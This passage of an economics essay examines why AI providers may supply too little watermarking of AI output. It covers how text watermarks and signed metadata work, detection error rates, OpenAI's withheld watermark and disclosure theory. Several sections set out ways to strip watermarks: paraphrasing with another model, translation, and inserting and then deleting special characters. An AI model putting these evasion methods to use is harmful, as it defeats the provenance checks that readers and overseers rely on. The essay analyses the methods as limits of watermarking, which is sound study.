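# Why AI providers may supply too little watermarking: disclosure economics, past labelling regimes and the case for mandates

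## What AI content marks are and who pays for them

A provenance mark is a signal attached to a text, picture, recording or other content that shows artificial intelligence (AI) made or altered it. In their survey *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) list several uses for such marks: tracing misinformation, detecting scam messages tailored to each victim, policing homework, and cleaning training data, since models that learn from too much machine-made text get worse.

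The provider, the company that supplies the AI system, is best placed to attach a mark because it controls the system when the content is generated. But it earns its money from users, the people and firms who operate the AI and pass its output on. Many of them would rather nobody could trace that output, such as students with essays due or copywriters whose clients expect human prose. Competition for these users may therefore leave marks scarcer than they should be. The usual proposed remedies are voluntary industry pledges and legal mandates. How much this problem matters depends first on what marks can do.

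### Three kinds of mark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, and software can find it only with a secret key. Pictures and audio can carry a similar hidden pattern more easily than text, because they contain a lot of detail that nobody notices.

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. The main open standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its notes are called Content Credentials. The provider's software records where the file came from and adds a cryptographic signature that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The signature proves only who vouched for the note and that nobody has changed it since. The note can hold much more than a watermark can, including how someone later edited the picture, but it can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture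 rather than in it. In its post *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI lists screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the causes. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, write that a signature should break when somebody alters the document, while an AI watermark should survive. They add that a missing credential would be suspicious only if nearly all content, including human work, carried one.

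A visible label is a caption, logo or spoken notice. It is the only mark a casual viewer can use directly, because it needs no software to read, but anyone with a cropping tool can remove it. Sometimes the user decides whether to include one at all. OpenAI, for example, tells people who want a visible mark on a generated image to ask for it in the prompt.

Plain text is especially hard to mark because a paragraph copied from a file into an email loses the file's metadata. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) concluded that statistical watermarks were the only workable watermarking technique for text.

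### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate and draws one at random. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and normally a random number determines which is chosen. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The result still looks random to anyone without the key. Because the choice varies with the preceding words, the model doesn't favour either word overall.

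Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe its steps:

1. The model draws several candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens together give each candidate a pseudorandom score, the g-value.
3. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament, where the higher g-value advances. More rounds, or layers, make a stronger watermark.
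4. The winner goes into the text, and the procedure starts again for the next token.

An older family of schemes uses the key to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then raises the odds of every green word, which changes what it is likely to write.

To check a passage, someone who holds the key recomputes the g-values and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains the test with coins. In human writing each g-value behaves like a fair coin worth 0 or 1, so the average sits near ½. In marked writing it sits higher. For n tokens and m layers the test statistic is

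z = (average g − ½) / √(1/(4mn))

and the detector reports a watermark when z passes a chosen threshold.

Short passages are harder to detect because n in that formula is smaller. With one layer, the simplest case, and a threshold that 1% of human texts cross by chance, a 200-token passage must average about 0.58 to count as marked. An 800-token passage needs only about 0.54, because chance variation evens out more over a longer text. If the watermark lifts the average to 0.55 at both lengths, the detector will catch roughly 18% of the short passages and 69% of the long ones.

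The watermark also requires text where the model can choose between several plausible words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key cannot affect the choice. Srinivasan ranks a children's story as easy to mark, computer code and maths homework as harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence as impossible. Proofreading has the same problem, since the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

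Nemecek and colleagues measured these limits by running the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. With the threshold at 1%, their detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code it did little better than guessing, and over a quarter of the code samples were identical with the watermark on and off. Companies may use stronger settings or better detectors. OpenAI can reportedly detect its watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, but in 17% once a quarter of the words change (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Light editing generally leaves some signal in a long text, but paraphrasing with a second model removes much of it, and translation by another tool removes all of it.

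### What a result can show

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that a detector wrongly flags as marked. If 10,000 students write their own essays and their university tests every essay with a detector that has a 1% false positive rate, it will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A stricter threshold would spare most of those students but would miss more model-written essays.

A detector's flags are less reliable when watermarked documents are rare. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine a platform that screens a million documents, of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. Even a good detector, which catches 90% of marked documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of unmarked ones, would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones.

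These errors differ in kind from those of the AI detectors already sold to schools, which have no key and classify text by its style. Critics found that style-based detectors flag non-native English writers more often than others, apparently because a restricted vocabulary looks predictable. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this finding does not transfer directly to watermark detectors, which look for a key instead of analysing style.

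A correct flag shows only that one provider's model probably contributed to the text. It cannot distinguish text the model wrote from text it heavily edited, and it doesn't show whether another company's model was involved, because that model would use a different key.

The absence of a flag proves even less. Suppose 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, half written by people and half by a model with the watermark that Nemecek and colleagues tested. The detector would flag 195 of the machine passages and about 5 of the human ones. Of the roughly 800 passages left unflagged, 305 would be the model's work. This assumes that all the machine text came from a watermarked model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other reasons for a blank result, including older models, unusual settings and text that someone has mixed into other writing. OpenAI likewise warns that a result of "not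 detected" does not rule out its own tools. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) says that a missing mark at least shows that an object is not unaltered AI output, but that would be true only if every AI system marked everything it produced and detectors never missed a mark.

### Who decides and who benefits

The user pays for the AI, and the provider decides whether to mark the text it produces. Most of the benefit of a mark goes to the reader, who may want to know where the text came from but has usually paid the provider nothing.

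An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people outside a transaction, as the cost of pollution does. A provenance mark, like a vaccination, partly benefits strangers. People tend to choose too little of something when they don't take its benefit to strangers into account.

Suppose that marking one user's output is worth $3 a month to everyone who reads it, costs the user $1 in lost convenience or lost custom, and costs the provider 10 cents to run. The mark is then worth $1.90 more than it costs. But the provider collects none of the $3. It faces the 10 cents and a user who will want $1 off the price or will try a rival, so it leaves the mark out. This is underprovision, meaning less marking than someone would choose if they counted the gains and losses of users, providers and readers alike. If the mark were worth only 80 cents to readers, leaving it out would be the right decision,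 because it would cost $1.10 in total.

It is debatable whether all of the user's loss should count. A student who can no longer pass off a chatbot's essay as their own loses only a benefit that depended on the teacher's ignorance. The definition counts that loss in full, which makes it harder to conclude that marks are too scarce.

Phan and colleagues argue that the party that pays for embedding a watermark may not be the one that benefits from verification, and that users can move to a competitor without watermarks. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) adds that marking has some reputational value to a provider, but argues that in a fast-moving market the incentive to keep users outweighs long-term governance goals. Both works offer this as reasoning about incentives. The strength of the effect depends on how many users are marking-sensitive, meaning that they would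 use a provider less, or leave it, because it marks its content.

The conflict is also weaker in some markets. Susser and colleagues think that firms which buy AI for customer service or programming may welcome marks because they want to know how much use they get for their money, although their employees may fear surveillance. A social network that runs its own image generator has readers among its customers and wants to know what appears in its feeds. The conflict is strongest where users take the output elsewhere, as with school essays, posts on other companies' platforms, and scientific papers. Susser and colleagues expect providers in these markets to have little motive to produce evidence that their tools were involved.

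Marking is also a matter of degree, because a provider chooses how strong to make the watermark, which products and countries to cover, and who may run the detector. The last choice matters a lot to readers, since a watermark they can't check is of little use to them. In late 2026 Anthropic limited its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and OpenAI limited its own to approved organisations. Both companies have a reason for caution, because repeated access to a detector helps people learn how to evade it, and anyone who obtains the key can forge the mark.

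### What marking costs honest users

Marking can harm users who have nothing to hide, so more of it is not automatically better. The most serious harm is false accusation. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is good enough for education, and *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, treats a guaranteed error rate as essential for any legal use. People may also misread a detector's result. Susser and colleagues imagine a professor who learns that an essay is 68% likely to contain machine-made text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. A person who disputes a flag may have to rely on the provider's own detector, since nobody else holds the key.

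Watermarks can also end up in work that AI has only tidied or translated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up their own drafts could leave an AI watermark in them. Anthropic expects that proofreading will often change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark because the model chooses every word. An author who writes in Polish and has Claude translate the text into English will therefore publish marked text, even if the ideas are original. Visible labels have caused the same problem. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, revised its labelling policy after users complained about AI labels on real photographs that they had only retouched.

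Such a mark matters more if audiences hold AI involvement against a work. Susser and colleagues cite early research in which people strongly preferred authentic content. If that attitude carries over to work that AI has only lightly edited, honest users are penalised for help that nobody would have minded from a human editor. The attitude may fade as AI assistance becomes ordinary.

Users also have to take the provider's word on privacy. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a person or an organisation. But a provider could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test could detect this.

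Researchers disagree about whether watermarks make writing worse. Google found no difference in users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly twenty million live responses from its Gemini models. Nemecek and colleagues found that SynthID-Text changed prose no more than a second run of the same model did. On code, the share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with one model and did not fall with the other. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested instead whether answers keep the facts in a document that the user has supplied. Under all six schemes tested, including a SynthID-style one, the watermark made more answers wrong than it corrected, so accuracy fell. The paper attributes part of the loss to drift, in which each changed word becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the model's attention to the source document weakens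 as it goes on.

That result is puzzling for schemes that leave the word probabilities unchanged. Unmarked answers can also contain factual errors, so watermarking should make an answer more accurate about as often as it makes one less accurate. The test settings may have distorted the probabilities, or reusing one key may have had some effect. Until someone runs the same comparison on the commercial systems, users who summarise medical notes or contracts have a reason to object to watermarks other than wanting to hide their use of AI.

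## OpenAI's unreleased text watermark, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI built a text watermark for its models in 2022 and had it ready for release by about mid-2023, but did not turn it on. The company also asked its users what they thought of the idea, so the case offers rare evidence of what a provider expected to lose by watermarking.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had joined OpenAI for a year, developed the watermark. He called it his main project there in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch. He reasoned that plagiarism, mass propaganda, impersonation and most other misuses of a language model depend on hiding the model's involvement, so a watermark would make nearly all of them harder.

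His scheme is simpler than the knockout tournament that Google later published. Both schemes score each candidate token using a secret key and the preceding tokens, but in his, when several tokens are equally likely, the model picks the one with the highest score. If scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, human writing averages 0.5, but the highest of four scores averages 0.8, so a text with many choices among four equally likely tokens soon becomes distinguishable from human writing.

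OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and let people look up a suspicious passage. Aaronson thought this might still be necessary in serious police cases, but a lookup service could reveal what other customers had been writing. A match would also be weak evidence for text that anyone might have produced, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. It survived small edits, but Aaronson conceded that paraphrasing with another AI would defeat it. He still hoped that OpenAI would include it in future models. Afterwards, a student in the audience asked him to hold it back until they graduated in May 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT's text until October 2026, and that it applied by default only in the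 European Union.

### The internal debate

OpenAI's first public answer to cheating was a classifier, released at the end of January 2023, that judged text by its style rather than by a watermark. In *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, O'Brien and Gecker (2023) presented it as an aid for teachers. According to Digital Trends, it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

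By August 2024, OpenAI staff had been debating for about two years whether to release the watermark, which had been ready for about a year. Most of what the public knows about the debate comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story of 4 August 2024, which drew on internal documents and people familiar with the project. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes its main passages. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one source told the newspaper. Employees wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. Supporters argued that the tool would help teachers a great deal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool*, while others worried that someone would decipher the watermark if too many people had the detector.

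According to the internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without a text length and a false positive rate. For comparison, a different watermark that OpenAI announced in 2026 catches about 95% of unedited 400-token passages on a favourable subject, with a target false positive rate of 1%.

The documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned worldwide, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the results of the second, which covered ChatGPT users. In that survey, 69% believed that cheating detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a competitor did not. The surveys fit the conflict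 between readers and users fairly well, since the general public, who mostly receive AI text, liked the idea of detecting it, while a large minority of the people who produce it expected to use ChatGPT less.

### OpenAI's reasons and the commercial one

OpenAI responded on the day of the story by updating an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company confirmed that the watermark existed and said it was still considering both the watermark and alternatives.

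OpenAI's main objection was that users could circumvent the watermark. They could run the text through a translation system or have another model reword it. More simply, they could ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters from the output. This works because the scores depend on neighbouring tokens, so after the deletion the detector computes its scores from sequences that the model never scored.

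OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who are not native English speakers. The harm would come from how readers reacted to correct detection of AI help, whereas the complaint about style-based detectors is that they misclassify such writers' own work as AI text. OpenAI added that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. It had therefore given priority to images and audio, where it saw higher risks.

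The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no ChatGPT subscriptions to protect, also makes the circumvention argument, pointing out that a less sophisticated AI without a watermark could do the rewording. But a watermark can be useful even if it can be removed. In a guide for Brookings, Srinivasan sets the more modest goal of making evasion enough trouble that most output from popular models stays identifiable. For example, a student who finishes an essay at midnight may not bother with a second tool.

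Willison gave both kinds of reason, arguing that determined cheats could choose from several good models without watermarks, so adding one would be ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. These claims conflict to some extent. The more easily ChatGPT's users can evade a watermark, the fewer of them should leave because of it. Both claims can hold only if users usually evade the mark by opening a rival's product, since someone who pastes an essay into another chatbot for rewording might as well have it write the essay.

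The order of events casts some doubt on whether circumvention was the deciding reason. Aaronson knew in 2022 that paraphrasing would defeat the scheme but still hoped OpenAI would release it, although the decision wasn't his. OpenAI also released other tools with comparable or worse faults. Its classifier wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated far more often than a well-set watermark detector would. OpenAI also attached C2PA metadata to its images while admitting that people could remove the metadata. OpenAI could answer that it had become more cautious after the classifier failed, and that fake images were the more urgent danger.

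The concern for non-native speakers is even harder to separate from the commercial motive. Someone who uses ChatGPT to polish their English and fears the stigma is also a customer who might switch to an unmarked rival, so withholding the watermark protects both that person and OpenAI's revenue.

Better evidence would show how OpenAI's decision depended on its competitors. If every rival marked its text, the commercial objection would mostly disappear, but paraphrasing would remove the watermark as easily as before. A memo in which OpenAI made release conditional on Google and Anthropic doing the same would suggest that competition was the obstacle. If most students in an internal trial had easily stripped the mark, that would suggest the obstacle was circumvention. The 2026 launch can't show which it was, because a company's compliance with a law reveals little about what it would have done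 voluntarily.

TechSpot concluded in 2024 that the survey was probably the main reason for the delay. That is plausible, and the *Journal*'s sources leave little doubt that OpenAI's staff worried about losing users. But no published account shows that this worry outweighed their other concerns.

### How many customers would OpenAI have lost?

Nearly 30% of respondents said they would use ChatGPT less, which does not mean that OpenAI would lose almost a third of its customers. If these respondents used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, total use would fall by about 3% if each cut back by a tenth, and by about 15% if each cut back by half.

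Less use doesn't necessarily mean less revenue either. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends fewer messages pays the same and costs less to serve, at least until they cancel. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue, though it loses the chance to sell them a subscription later. The revenue at risk depends on how many of the 30% were paying, which the reported figures don't show.

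People also predict their own behaviour badly. Respondents who dislike watermarks lose nothing by saying they would use ChatGPT less, and may hope that the answer will influence the company. If watermarking were introduced, they might stay because the rival's model is worse or moving their work is a nuisance. The survey could also underestimate the loss of use, since a student may not want to tell OpenAI that they use ChatGPT to cheat.

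OpenAI asked about a case where it marked its text and a rival did not, so the answers are weak evidence of what would happen if all providers marked theirs. They also do not show why people objected. Since 69% of users expected false accusations, some of the 30% may have feared an unreliable detector more than an accurate one. A low published error rate and a fair way to appeal might have changed their minds.

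OpenAI could have learned much more from a trial in which it turned on the watermark for a random group of accounts, told those users about it, and compared their use and cancellations with everyone else's over several months. It would have needed to tell them because users wouldn't leave over a watermark they didn't know about.

### How readers treat work labelled as AI

Students who cheat have a reason to want unmarked text. A commenter under the Daily Nous post described another user who would want it, someone who produces a good government report with AI that officials would reject if they knew AI had written it. Whether such users are right to worry depends on how readers respond to AI labels, and experiments have found quite different responses.

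The clearest evidence of a penalty for disclosing AI use comes from social media. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025), in *Made with AI*, analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced AI disclosures, and ran six preregistered experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement because viewers took the label as a sign of less effort and felt less connected to the creator. They did not think the content was worse or worry about manipulation. The loss was smaller when the disclosure suggested more effort. A freelance writer might face the same reaction from a client who is paying partly for the writer's time.

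A label can also hurt sales, though not always because people distrust AI. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of a large online car seller in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. The site showed most of them a summary of customer reviews. Some summaries listed both strengths and weaknesses, and others listed only strengths. The label credited AI, a human editor or nobody.

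On summaries with both strengths and weaknesses, the AI label raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97% of cars viewed. But it halved the purchase rate, from 0.10% to 0.05% (70 sales to 38). With so few sales, the true fall could be anywhere from about a fifth to about two-thirds. On summaries that listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 sales with it and 85 without), though appointment requests fell from 2.70% to 2.47%.

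Choi and colleagues think buyers found the AI summaries more credible because they assumed the AI had gone through a large number of reviews. A weakness mentioned in a summary then sounded like a widespread fault, which matters when a car costs about $62,000. If this explanation is right, the seller lost sales because readers trusted the AI. Whatever the explanation, the seller would have a reason to drop the label.

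*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. Willingness to share the post fell by only 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, too little to distinguish from no effect. Since every image was misleading, these results are weak evidence of how much labels penalise honest work. Wittenberg and colleagues caution that stated intentions may not match what people do online, a weakness that OpenAI's survey shares.

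Labelling a written argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing drugs. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought the author was but had no significant effect on support for the policy, on how accurate people judged the message to be, or on whether they intended to share it. However, "expert AI model" is a flattering description, and the researchers chose topics on which few people hold strong views. A plain "AI-generated" label on a personal essay could put readers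 off more.

The penalty therefore seems to depend on what the reader wants from the work. A reader weighing an argument can judge it without knowing who wrote it, but a fan following a creator or a teacher grading a student cares who did the work. Marking-sensitive users have most reason to fear readers who care about authorship.

All four studies used visible labels. A hidden watermark affects readers only if somebody runs the detector and reports the result, so the expected harm to a user is the severity of the reader's reaction multiplied by the chance of a check. That chance is close to one for a student whose university tests every essay, but it may be close to zero for a blogger.

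Wittenberg and colleagues warn that when only some AI content is labelled, viewers may assume that the rest is genuine. If so, users gain more from a provider that doesn't mark its output when other providers mark theirs.

### Why Google marked Gemini's text

In 2024, before any legal duty to mark text applied, Google was already using SynthID-Text to watermark text from its Gemini models, while ChatGPT's text carried no watermark. Google had put itself in the position that OpenAI's survey described, with a watermark that its main rival lacked.

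In October 2024, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* on a live test in Gemini that compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on watermarked and unwatermarked answers. The rates were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably damage the answers. The test didn't measure whether people object to being traceable, because users couldn't tell which answers were marked. People may respond differently when a watermark is announced, as the writer John Gruber did when he attacked Claude's in August 2026. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) describes that dispute.

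Google's watermark also gave students almost no reason to avoid Gemini, because an ordinary teacher could not check an essay for it. In August 2024, as Daily Nous noted, Google's text detector was still in beta testing and not widely available. A detection portal followed in May 2025, but only for journalists, researchers and media professionals on a waiting list, according to the blogger mvidmar. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had been debating a tool that its supporters wanted schools to use. Google's decision therefore shows only that a provider will watermark text voluntarily when few people can detect the watermark.

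Google also stood to gain more from marking than OpenAI did. Its search engine and YouTube handle huge amounts of other people's content, so it has its own reasons to know what is machine-made. It can also use the marks to keep Gemini's output out of the data that trains later models. In the externality argument, this makes Google one of the readers, so it collects part of the benefit itself. Losing some chatbot users would also hurt Google less, since most of its revenue comes from advertising, while OpenAI depended heavily on ChatGPT.

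Google may also have been preparing early for the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, two years before its duty to mark AI output took effect. Another possible motive was to encourage rivals to adopt its SynthID text watermark, so that Google would no longer be the only large provider whose text carried a mark. Google released the code for other developers to use, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic later built Claude's watermark on SynthID, but only once the EU required one.

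## Why sellers disclose without being forced, and why watermarks differ

Economists have a reason to expect sellers to disclose facts about their products even when no law requires it. If buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, every seller with something better to report will report it, a process called unraveling. If this worked for AI text, providers would watermark their output voluntarily and a mandate would add little.

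### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may state the number, state a minimum or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. By the same reasoning, buyers take a promise of at least six to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well give the true number.

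The argument also works with many sellers. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If nobody discloses, every seller gets $50, the price for average quality. The seller of quality 100 is the most underpaid, so it discloses and gets $100. That slightly lowers the average quality of the silent sellers, which gives the next-best seller more reason to disclose. Once everyone above 50 has disclosed, the average among the silent sellers is 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too, and the average falls to 12.5. The process ends only when it reaches a seller of quality zero, who has nothing to gain from disclosing.

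Grossman argues that buyers can work out in advance that only the worst seller would keep quiet, even if they have never watched this happen and have no experience with the seller.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of evidence about a product and can hide any of them but not falsify them. The salesman can always show everything, so he hides evidence only if the buyer will then rate the product at least as highly as the full evidence would justify. But a buyer who understands salesmen is right on average, so he can't overrate some products without underrating others, and a salesman with an underrated product would have shown the evidence. Hiding evidence therefore never improves the buyer's opinion. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

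Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the government need only ban lying. He thought broad disclosure laws could do harm, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury the useful facts among irrelevant ones. But he told readers to treat his conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly, partly because externalities then matter.

The argument depends on several conditions:

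- The seller knows the quality and can prove it, and cannot get away with lying.
- Proving it costs little or nothing.
- Buyers know that a silent seller has something to disclose.
- Buyers agree on what counts as better.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- The person who learns the information is the person who pays the seller.

An apple seller meets most of these easily. The need for agreement among buyers is less obvious. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) found that sellers may reveal too little when buyers rank products differently. For example, a restaurant that doesn't say how hot its curry is may attract both people who like it mild and those who like it hot. Either answer would lose it some customers, so its silence doesn't show that the curry is bad.

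### Costly disclosure and sellers with nothing to disclose

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, asked whether a free market gives businesses enough reason to disclose. A cost of disclosure changes the example above. Suppose that proving quality requires a $10 laboratory test. A seller of quality x then keeps x − 10 after disclosing. If everyone below x stays silent, silence pays their average, which is x/2. The seller therefore discloses only if

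x − 10 > x/2, which means x > 20.

The bottom fifth of sellers stay silent and get $10 each. A higher cost keeps more of them silent, and at $50 nobody discloses.

Jovanovic concluded that the market produces too much disclosure, even though a fifth of sellers in the example stay silent. The other four-fifths spend $10 each on tests, an average of $8 per seller across the whole market. Buyers pay a fair price on average with or without the tests, so the spending only shifts income from worse sellers to better ones. Jovanovic proposed a subsidy for sales without disclosure rather than a mandate, but he cautioned that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

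Economic theory therefore doesn't predict that sellers always disclose too little. In the example, a seller with a good product collects the whole price increase from disclosure, including the part that comes at other sellers' expense, which can lead it to disclose too much. An AI provider that marks text collects little of the benefit, so it may watermark too little.

Disclosure can also fail when buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back facts such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the earnings. In the explanation that grew out of this work, investors don't know whether a silent manager has a forecast. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with sufficiently bad news then "pool"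 with sellers who have received none, by staying silent.

In the market with qualities from 0 to 100, suppose that tests are free again but half of the sellers have never had one. Their goods are worth $50 on average, and they have nothing to disclose. Buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who are hiding a bad result, so they pay both groups the same price, about $41. Every tested seller below 41 therefore stays silent. Even if only one seller in ten is untested, tested sellers below about 24 stay silent, and they outnumber the untested sellers by about two to one.

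### How people respond to silence in the laboratory

Unraveling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. If the theory were right, senders would show every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would answer silence with a guess of 1.

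Senders showed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders seem to have understood this, because how much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. For example, if a receiver guesses 2 when the sender stays silent, a sender who holds a 1 gains a full point by hiding it.

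If buyers are modestly gullible, unraveling can stop well short of the bottom. Suppose buyers in the earlier market price a silent seller's product halfway between the market average of $50 and the true average for silent sellers. Every seller whose product is worth less than about $33 will then stay silent, and buyers will pay about $33 for products worth about $17 on average.

A game with abstract numbers can't show how wary people are in a real market. Nutrition labels, covered in a later section, test that better. But the finding about feedback probably applies to AI text, because the reader of a blog post may never learn who or what wrote it, whereas someone who buys a half-empty box of apples finds out when they open it.

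### Why a watermark doesn't start the process

An apple seller who doesn't disclose loses money because buyers offer less. An AI provider's customer already knows that the text came from a model, so has no reason to pay less if it is unmarked. People who later read the text may be suspicious, but they will suspect the person who sent it, so the provider loses nothing. Grossman thought that disclosure was almost obvious in a market that new sellers could freely enter, because a good seller would always want to stand out from the bad ones, but a new AI provider may stand out by leaving its text unmarked.

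The theory fits better if we treat the user as the seller. A freelance writer, for example, sells an article to an editor, who both pays for it and wants to know where it came from. But unraveling starts with the best seller, who must be able to prove that they are the best. If the editor prefers human work, the best seller is someone who wrote the article without AI. Watermarking doesn't help that writer prove it, because finding no watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the article.

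Sellers in some other markets get around this problem with labels that certify that a product is free of something, as makers of non-GMO food do. There is no equally simple test to show that a text was written without AI.

Editors and other readers often hold AI involvement against a work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most earlier studies. Half of the participants saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and half saw it without a label. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, cites a similar finding that people trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated.

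Part of the penalty may come from readers wrongly assuming that AI did all the work. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of ways to credit AI in social media feeds, cites research by Altay and Gilardi that links distrust of AI-labelled headlines to this assumption. A journalist who used a model only to shorten a headline could therefore expect a label to make readers judge the headline too harshly.

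The experiments with policy messages and car reviews showed that the penalty isn't universal. The market is therefore closer to de Meza's case, in which buyers disagree about what is better. A firm whose clients admire its use of AI might welcome a mark, but a provider that also serves users who would be penalised for using AI can't assume that marking will please its customers.

Human writers have no watermark to show, so they also stay silent, like the untested sellers in Dye's theory. Those sellers were of average quality, so buyers valued silence below the average once bad sellers joined them. But for readers who prefer human work, human writers are the best sellers in the market, so an AI user who avoids the mark joins the group those readers trust most.

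Milgrom also considered an outcome in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He dismissed it because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. But a reader without access to the detector has to ignore even a precise text watermark, and a provider gains little goodwill from readers by adding one.

### Why wider marking makes unmarked text more valuable

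Suppose AI wrote half of all texts and people wrote the other half, and a detector finds every intact mark and never flags human writing. If 40% of AI texts carry a detectable mark, then 20 of every 100 texts are marked. The other 80 are 50 human texts and 30 AI texts, so an unmarked text has a 37.5% chance of being AI-written. If 90% of AI texts carry a mark, only 5 of the 55 unmarked texts are AI-written, and the chance falls to about 9%.

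In general, if a is the share of texts that AI wrote and m is the share of those that carry a detectable mark, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(AI | unmarked) = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)].

The probability that unmarked text is AI-generated falls as m rises, so readers have good reason to trust unmarked text more when marking is common. To see what that trust is worth, suppose an editor would pay $100 for an article known to be human, $40 for one known to be AI, and the expected value when unsure.

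| AI texts with a detectable mark | Chance that an unmarked text is AI | Price of an unmarked article | Gain from avoiding a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $70.00 | $30.00 |
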